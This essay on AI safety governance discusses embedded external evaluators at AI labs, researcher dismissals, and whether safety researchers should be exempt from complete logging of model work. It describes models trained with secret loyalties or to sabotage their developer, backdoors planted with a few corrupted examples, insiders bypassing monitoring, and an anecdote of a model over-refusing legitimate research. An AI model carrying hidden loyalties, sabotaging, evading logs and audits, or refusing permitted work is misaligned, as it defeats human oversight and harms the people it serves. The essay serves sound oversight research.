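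CNA's account doesn't mention activations, gradients or weights. However, Anthropic has said that its risk assessments now regularly use interpretability, and that all recent system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models) include evidence from it. If the evaluators' access is roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk teams, they can presumably at least see those results. Direct use of the internals is harder to reconcile with the ban on architecture information, because raw activations reveal the size of a layer and the weights reveal nearly everything the ban is meant to hide. Anthropic could avoid this problem with tools that return only finished results, such as probe scores.

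It is also unclear whether Anthropic logs what the six do. They use company hardware and internal systems, so the company could record them by whatever means it uses for employees. The Indian Express reported that in early October the companies and evaluators were also discussing having laboratory staff watch embedded teams as they worked. An observer might discourage someone from copying secrets but would produce a poor record of an experiment. Anthropic plans to publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators by December 15, 2026, covering what access they need and how to protect their independence.

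METR has the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outsiders:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations of an agreed question | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access afterwards. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was in talks with Hugging Face. The tiers reflect how much Anthropic trusts an organisation, so a capable newcomer may have to wait in the first tier before it can publish freely.

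The publication rights were new. As recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict editorial control over embedded evaluators' reports, two people told Reuters. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these organisations can use model snapshots, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the staff responsible, depending on the assessment.

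The four agreements differ a great deal:

| Assessor | What it will study | What the published terms include |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Snapshots from the run, transcripts, and records from the monitors |
| Apollo | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and flagged behaviours |
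| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site, with selected models, the tests and their results |
| Goodfire | Training runs, through the models' internals | Interpretability researchers using Goodfire's own software |

Goodfire's agreement is the only one that plainly involves reading model internals. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but it will also publish some of what it learns. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the arrangement as a lot like contract work. It may also be the most informative test so far of whether outsiders can do interpretability on a leading closed model, if Goodfire explains how it got access to the activations and what OpenAI let it take away.

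Critics said the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. She and others explain in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

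Apollo won the right to explain its limits in public, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as an essential part of the agreement. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. A complete research log would help, because an assessor who heard about an experiment from an employee could look it up.

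Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's October request for access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have, including training code and simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR's proposal.

The earlier inquiry into the Hugging Face attack suggests that more time would help investigators at least as much as more files. OpenAI evidently had plenty of records of the incident, but the three outside researchers, two of them from METR, had six days on site in total, which was too little time to read them properly. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents'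 findings often missed key details or were wrong and overconfident.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported the statement. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, alleged that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation that was helping to analyse OpenAI's models. OpenAI didn't publicly identify the organisation or the material, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*.

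The three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and all had posted publicly about AI safety in the weeks before their dismissals. In November they criticised the terms OpenAI offered its new assessors, arguing that these make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to do so after Altman's promise. thezvi takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified but thinks they could discourage other staff from sharing information with outside safety researchers.

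Outsiders don't know what the researchers shared, so they can't tell whether OpenAI punished a serious leak or an attempt to help an investigation it had invited. OpenAI also hasn't explained how it discovered the sharing, so the case reveals little about how thoroughly it records research. The case does show that staff can lose their jobs over what an internal investigation finds, which gives safety researchers a practical reason to care who can search logs of their work.

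## Should researchers be exempt from complete logging?

Safety researchers could ask companies to exempt them from logging. They could argue that they build alarming models for good reasons, that they work under time pressure, and that managers they have criticised might search the records. But someone with bad reasons would want to build some of the same models and would benefit just as much from the exemption.

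### Why an exemption is risky

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger at length in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which a research institute published on how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power over a country. They don't discuss an exemption for researchers, but their argument leads to a conclusion about one:

1. Insiders could gain enormous power from a model that secretly serves them, or from being the only people who can use a very capable model without safeguards.
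2. People inside AI companies are in the best position to make such models.
3. Alignment researchers make similar models on purpose.
4. The work looks much the same in both cases, so nobody can write a rule that blocks one and allows the other.
5. If research goes unlogged, so does the easiest route for an abuser.

Seizing power has always taken the cooperation of many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can resign or tell the press. Forethought worries that AI systems could replace these people and would do what the leader told them. This could happen even where the public insists on AI that obeys the law, if someone alters a model to be secretly loyal to the leader. Inside a company, that model could help build its successor and pass the loyalty on, until some later version runs weapons or government offices.

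All of this depends on models far more capable than those of April 2025, when Davidson and his co-authors were writing. They thought it would be very difficult at that time to secretly plant a loyalty in a prominent model, because it took so much technical work. They expect this to become easier once AI systems do most AI research, since an executive could then have those systems do the work, with fewer colleagues around to notice. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, and called the number "very made up".

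The argument doesn't depend on that number, because an employee who wanted a helpful-only model for an ordinary cyberattack would also prefer access that left no record.

Forethought considers company leaders the greatest danger. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) also lists executives among the people a model might secretly serve, alongside hostile states. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Davidson whether a company's head of alignment would also be well placed to create such a model. Davidson thought the staff who run the late stages of training, which give a model its personality and goals, were best placed. But he said an ideal conspiracy would also include the people who test models for hidden faults, since they could make sure the tests found nothing. Both said they didn't know exactly how the companies divide up this work. Even so, the team with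 the best claim to an exemption from complete logging is one that a conspirator would especially want to recruit.

Researchers already train models to have secret loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open models to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions and behave normally otherwise. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026), auditors limited to inputs and outputs couldn't tell these models from normal ones under realistic conditions. Direct questioning never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its broad form. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that researchers build many more such models and share them.

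Anthropic has done something similar. It trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The models generally did this only when Anthropic's staff used them. Anthropic then used them in a blind auditing game. Anyone who saw only the training jobs would have seen employees teaching a model to harm their own company.

Forethought considers whether companies could train their AI research assistants to refuse work on disloyal models or on models without safeguards. But "it seems hard to distinguish illegitimate attempts to do this from completely legitimate attempts", such as research on audits or tests of dangerous abilities. Filan asked Davidson about a well-intentioned case, in which an employee secretly adds code that stops a model from helping with coups. Davidson was uneasy because it is "such a similar act to introducing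 secret loyalties", and thought that companies should treat all secret tampering as taboo.

We have some evidence of what happens when a company blocks requests by their content instead. *Model access for third-parties* (2026), an online post, predicted that safeguards would do little to hinder safety researchers outside the companies, since its author hadn't heard any complaints. But in the comments, one researcher said that cyber safeguards had been "a huge issue" for their work on controlling untrusted models, and a member of Forethought's own staff said that Fable, one of Anthropic's models, often blocked strategy research unrelated to hacking. These are a few anecdotes about public products, but they suggest that recording doubtful work and asking about it later would annoy researchers less than refusing it.

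Forethought proposes a similar scheme, in which companies would allow work of this kind by default, log it, and later check it against the official duties of the person who did it. They could also make models without safeguards available only through interfaces that log their use. But Forethought acknowledges that any fine-tuning might produce a model that breaks the rules, and that technical staff fine-tune models all the time. It says closing this gap needs more research. Exempting researchers from complete logging would deliberately leave the gap open.

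A small calculation gives a feel for the cost. Suppose a conspirator has to take five steps to get a disloyal model into use, and someone reviewing the log has a 20% chance of noticing each one. The chance that they notice at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

If the first three steps count as research and nobody logs them, only two checks remain, and the chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.8² = 36%. The 20% figure is invented, and a senior conspirator might defeat all five checks at once. But weak checks add up, and a research exemption would remove the earliest ones, which come before anyone relies on the altered model.

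### One model organism and its log

Suppose a company wants to know whether its auditors could find a secret loyalty. Ana, who works on audits, builds a model organism for them to practise on. Using the fields described earlier, the log for the project might look like this:

| Day | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Filed a plan for one model loyal to an invented politician, to test four auditors. Her manager, Ben, approved it |
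| 2 | Ana | Had a helpful-only model write 4,000 conversations that show the loyalty |
| 3 | Ana | Trained an adapter on them, starting from the company's main internal model, and saved the result as "organism 12" |
| 4 | Ana | Let the four auditors query organism 12 |
| 5–18 | Auditors | Sent 2,600 requests |
| 12 | Carl | Copied organism 12 to the storage area of the team that prepares models for customers |
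| 30 | Nobody | The plan promised that Ana would delete organism 12 by this date, but there is no record that she did |

From this, a reviewer can trace organism 12 back to the model it came from and forward to everyone who queried or copied it. She still can't tell why Ana made it, and reading the training data might not help much. Dave Banerjee points out in *Secretly loyal AIs* (2025) that a model can sometimes pick up a trait from harmless-looking text written by another model that has it, so an auditor could read every line and see nothing wrong. The log therefore has to record where the training data came from, including which model wrote it.

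A reviewer who checks the entries against people's duties is using information from outside the log. Ana's job is to build models like this. Carl prepares models for customers and has no part in the exercise, so the reviewer would ask him about the copy on day 13, before anyone has merged it into anything. He may have a good reason, such as testing whether the checks before a release would catch a disloyal model. The reviewer can then ask who else knew about the test and why Ana's plan doesn't mention it.

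This check works best on people with narrow jobs. It would do little to constrain Ana, whose job includes building disloyal models. It would work even worse on the chief executive, whose duties cover almost everything the company does and whom Forethought would most want to watch. If Ben were colluding with Ana, his approval would be worthless. A second approval from another team would help with that, as would following up on whether the auditors got their model, whether Ana wrote up the results, and why organism 12 still exists.

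The company could also make honest projects easier to recognise by requiring practice models to be loyal only to invented people. A run that named a real executive or politician would then stand out. One scientific drawback is that loyalty to an invented politician may be easier or harder to detect than loyalty to a real one, because the model has learned a lot about the real politician and nothing about the invented one. Researchers who needed a real name could ask for one more signature.

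If organism 12 turned up in a product a year later, the log of who copied it would be Ana's best defence. Logs could protect companies too. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended, according to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, but outsiders had no good way to check. With a complete record of Grok's training, a trusted reviewer could at least have looked for a training run intended to produce that behaviour.

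### What an exemption would protect

The case for an exemption has to be pieced together, partly from complaints about friction and partly from concessions by people who favour logging.

Forethought concedes that many of its security measures could reduce productivity or create legal risk. Banerjee expects "a non-negligible productivity tax" from measures that include tamper-proof logs, and rates building them as a medium-hard engineering problem. A team of 100 safety researchers that lost 5% of its time would lose the work of five people, perhaps in the years when it mattered most. But as the comparison with medical research suggested, keeping a record probably slows research much less than keeping researchers away from the model. If the company logs everyone, logging also slows the teams making models more capable, so safety work doesn't fall behind them. A good reason to spend money on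 convenient logging, as Forethought argues, is that a powerful person will find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that doesn't slow anyone down.

A more serious objection is that logs record only people who use the logged interface. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, from May 2026, Banerjee worries most about company leaders and state actors. He writes that senior executives and technical leads can obtain helpful-only models and bypass monitoring. An insider with her own copy of the weights can also work unobserved. On this view, logging would burden honest researchers and do nothing to stop the people it is meant to catch.

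This argument is right about a log that the chief executive can switch off, but it is less convincing about logging in general. Forethought thinks that many people who might abuse their position are opportunists, who would act if they had the chance but wouldn't dismantle a safeguard to create one. Dismantling it would also alert others. An exemption would make unlogged work normal, so abuse would be easier to start and harder to notice. If nobody is exempt, a run that appears on a cluster but not in the log is a reason to ask questions, whoever started it. For the same reason, *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that companies control access to their training systems on a "zero-trust" basis, which means checking every request no matter who sends it, "including for executives".

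The objection safety researchers may feel most strongly is that complete logs could expose dissenters. The version here is a reconstruction, not any particular person's argument. Executives control the log, and could use it to find out who ran an experiment that embarrassed the company, or who has been running unusual tests on a model they want to release. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* says that companies should at minimum log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs and follow up on anything worrying. Taken literally, "all internal use" includes an employee asking the company's assistant how to word a complaint to a regulator. OpenAI's dismissals of three researchers make the fear easy to understand, though they don't prove that companies use logs this way, since it isn't publicly known whether any log of research played a part.

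Forethought's own recommendations strengthen the objection. It wants companies to give whistleblowers secure channels and protect them from retaliation, because they may be the only people who can expose a plot by executives. On AXRP, Davidson encouraged employees to decide in advance what would make them speak out, and to seek positive confirmation that nobody could secretly build a loyalty into the company's models. Logging meant to check executives would remove another check on them if it scared employees out of speaking up.

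An exemption for researchers is still a poor remedy. It wouldn't protect a dissenter in the sales or security team. Management would also decide who counted as a researcher, and could grant the status to a team it trusted to keep quiet. Limiting what the log covers and who can open it would be better. A record of what people did to models doesn't have to include their messages or what they say in meetings, and the company could keep conversations with its assistant in a separate store with stricter rules.

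Another argument for exemption is that colleagues already watch each other, so perhaps researchers don't need a log if many people have the same access. Forethought wants companies to share their strongest AI research tools with employees from several teams and with outside auditors, so that no small group pulls far ahead. Davidson and Filan agreed that if a company told all its staff about a coup and asked them to keep it secret, the story would soon be in the news.

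But everyone on Ana's corridor could have a helpful-only model and still not know what she trained on Tuesday. She may also have fewer colleagues as AI systems take over research. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* thinks access to the best models may shrink to a small, possibly secret group, even inside the leading company.

Logging could help keep access wide. The same commenter expects companies to rely less on trusting their staff and more on interfaces that would be safe even if an adversary got an employee's access, and thinks this would make it easier to let outsiders in. A company that knows what 300 people are doing with a helpful-only model has less reason to restrict it to 20. This suggests checking whether a logging rule mainly leads managers to cut the number of people with access. If it does, it may increase the danger that Forethought describes, which is worst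 when very few people have a dangerous ability.

### Rules between the extremes

A company doesn't have to choose between recording nothing and reviewing everything. It could combine several of the rules below.

| Rule | Risk it mainly reduces | Research it burdens most |
|---|---|---|
| Log by default, review later | Quiet misuse by staff with ordinary jobs | Very little, apart from unusual projects that need explaining |
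| Several sign-offs | One person acting alone | Quick, exploratory fine-tuning |
| Stricter rules for large compute | New and powerful models that are disloyal or have no safeguards | Large training runs |
| Exemption for small or open models | None, but it frees reviewers for other work | None. It relieves much of interpretability research |
| Strict checks before a model enters use | Altered models reaching customers or colleagues | Projects meant for products |
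| Logs held outside management | Executives altering the record | Work that involves trade secrets |
| Sealed logs | Retaliation, and leaks of unpublished ideas | Little day to day, though investigations take longer |

Forethought suggests logging by default and reviewing later, which would probably take a manageable amount of staff time. Suppose a company's staff run 2,000 jobs a year that train or use models without safeguards, and one of those jobs is abusive. If a program flags 5% of the honest jobs because they don't fit the person's approval or duties, a reviewer who spends two hours on each of the roughly 100 flags would need 200 hours, or five weeks. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be abuse, so the reviewer would spend nearly all her time talking to honest colleagues. The company would therefore need to treat flags as routine questions and keep them off people's records. The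 reviewer would also need to check flags promptly. If she looked only once a quarter, Carl's copy could sit in the customer team's storage for three months.

The second option is for several people to approve sensitive work in advance. Forethought suggests training AI research assistants to help with such work only after several people have explicitly approved it. Each approval should cover a whole project, as in Ana's plan, because approving every run would be impractical for someone who fine-tunes a model ten times in an afternoon. The approvers should also come from different teams, since two friends who approve each other's plans provide little protection. Forethought similarly recommends that different teams control different stages of development.

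Forethought would also require more signatures and closer review for projects that use a lot of computing power, because it thinks they are more likely to produce a loyalty that nobody else can detect, or a powerful model without safeguards. Davidson adds that monitoring large uses of computing helps whether the culprit is a person or a misaligned AI system. The rule is easy to apply and would rarely affect most interpretability researchers. But small jobs can be dangerous too, and a weight edit takes only seconds. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 corrupted training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, with so little loss of performance that testers might miss it. A threshold for computing power is therefore a good way to choose projects for extra scrutiny, but it shouldn't determine which ones go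 unlogged.

Exempting small or already open models from complete logging is mostly harmless. Anyone can download GPT-2 or Gemma and edit it at home, so a company gains very little by recording its own staff doing so. Much interpretability research uses models like these. But the exemption should depend on what the company uses the model for, because a small classifier that monitors its AI agents needs a careful record even if it started as an open model. And once a researcher moves her method from a small open model to the company's own model, the log should include the code she brings.

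Banerjee gives a reason to exempt weaker closed models as well. He argued in October 2025 that nobody would gain anything by planting a loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, because the model wasn't capable enough to act on it. He expected a malicious insider to wait for a model that could stage a coup, plant loyalties in its successors, or persuade people better than any human could. But he thought a model might need only junior-level skill in engineering, security and research to plant loyalties in its successors, if it could also finish a project alone and hide the traces. An exemption based on capability might therefore not last long. Forethought wants companies to set precedents early, and researchers would find it easier to get used to logging before the models became dangerous than during a crisis.

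A company could also be relaxed about experiments but strictly control how their results are used. Banerjee observes that altering your own copy of a model is much easier than getting the altered version adopted as the company's main model. He recommends that every new main model go through a process with a permanent audit trail, signatures from independent teams and regular outside audits. Many alignment researchers would like this arrangement, since most of their models are never released or adopted. However, someone can misuse a helpful-only model without releasing it, and the people checking a release can't trace where an adapter came from if nobody recorded it. The arrangement works better with a minimal log of experiments that records who ran what, when, on which model, and what new models resulted.

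### Who should hold the log?

Forethought thinks that information about how a company uses its AI should go to several groups, including a significant number of its own employees, government officials, legislators from all the major parties, safety institutes and independent auditors. It wants more than one outside group to have this information because it considers heads of state, like company leaders, among the people most likely to attempt a coup. If a company sent its log only to the government, it would be relying on people who might attempt a coup themselves.

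Stix and colleagues recommend that each company create a board and a dedicated team to supervise how it uses its own most advanced systems, and that it share critical information with cleared staff and government agencies. An internal team would understand what it was reading, but an executive could overrule it more easily than an outside one.

Under either plan, some logs should be open only to certain readers. Ana's entries amount to instructions for making a disloyal model. In a comment on *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a coauthor argued that it is good and perhaps necessary to make such models but bad to explain how, and that researchers could publish their studies of the models without the method. Davidson said in the AXRP interview that if the people who train models can read the auditors' code, they can train a model to pass the audit. So the auditors should be able to read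 the training team's log, but the training team should not be able to read the auditors' log, which someone outside both teams has to read.

Some of these conflicts look easier with ordinary cryptography. The two arrangements that follow are reconstructions, built from standard techniques.

In the first, outsiders hold proof that nobody has changed the log, but not the log itself. After each entry *e*ₙ, the server calculates a short code

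*c*ₙ = *H*(*c*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ),

where *H* is a hash function like the one used to identify a set of weights, and *c*ₙ₋₁ is the code for the previous entry. Each code therefore depends on everything that came before it. Every evening the company sends the latest code to an auditor, a staff representative and a regulator, who learn nothing about the research from it. If an executive later rewrites what happened on day 12, every code from then on changes and no longer matches the outsiders' copies. Researchers wouldn't notice any of this. The weakness is that an entry nobody wrote leaves no trace. The company could look for missing entries by comparing the log with other records, such as the total processor time its cluster used, but a two-second weight edit would vanish into the rounding.

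Copies of the models would usefully supplement those codes. Davidson suggested on AXRP that companies could deposit their weights in a secure place outside their control, where testers with better methods could examine them years later. Someone who planted a loyalty in a model could then not count on deleting the evidence. Filan pointed out that somebody would have to check that the deposited model was the one the company was running, and Davidson thought comparing hashes would be enough. The drawback is that thieves would have one more raw copy to target.

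In the second arrangement, the company encrypts the log so that no single person can open it. Suppose the key is 7. The company picks another number at random, say 3, and gives three people the values 7 + 3 = 10, 7 + 6 = 13 and 7 + 9 = 16. Any two of them can work out the key. The first two, for example, see that the values go up by 3 each time, so the number before 10 must be 7. One person alone can't, and real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which one value alone leaves every possible key equally likely. The three people might be the company's head of security, a representative elected by the staff, and an outside auditor. Management couldn't then search the log for troublemakers on its own, and the other two could open it if management refused.

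They would need to agree in advance on when to open it, for instance:

- when the company finds a model in use that matches nothing in the log;
- when an audit turns up signs of a hidden loyalty;
- when a court orders it;
- when an employee accused of misconduct asks for the entries about her own work.

They should normally open only the entries that bear on the question, and tell the people concerned. This would protect dissenters and unpublished ideas much better than a log that managers can search. But it would make routine review harder, because the reviewer who should be asking Carl about his copy couldn't see the entry for it. The company could have a program check each entry before sealing it and report only that something didn't fit. Even then, an investigation would start slowly, and if AI progress became as fast as Forethought fears, a group that needed only a few weeks might finish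 before the three people had agreed to look.

Companies would have to test these rules to learn which mixture works. Forethought recommends that a designated team try, under the most realistic conditions possible, to obtain models without safeguards and to plant secret loyalties. Davidson would also like researchers to measure how much defenders need to see, such as the training code or the data, before they reliably catch someone trying to hide a loyalty. A company could start with Ana's exercise. After the auditors finish, it could ask a trusted employee to copy a harmless organism into the customer team's storage without warning the people who review the log, and record how many days pass before one of them asks about the copy.
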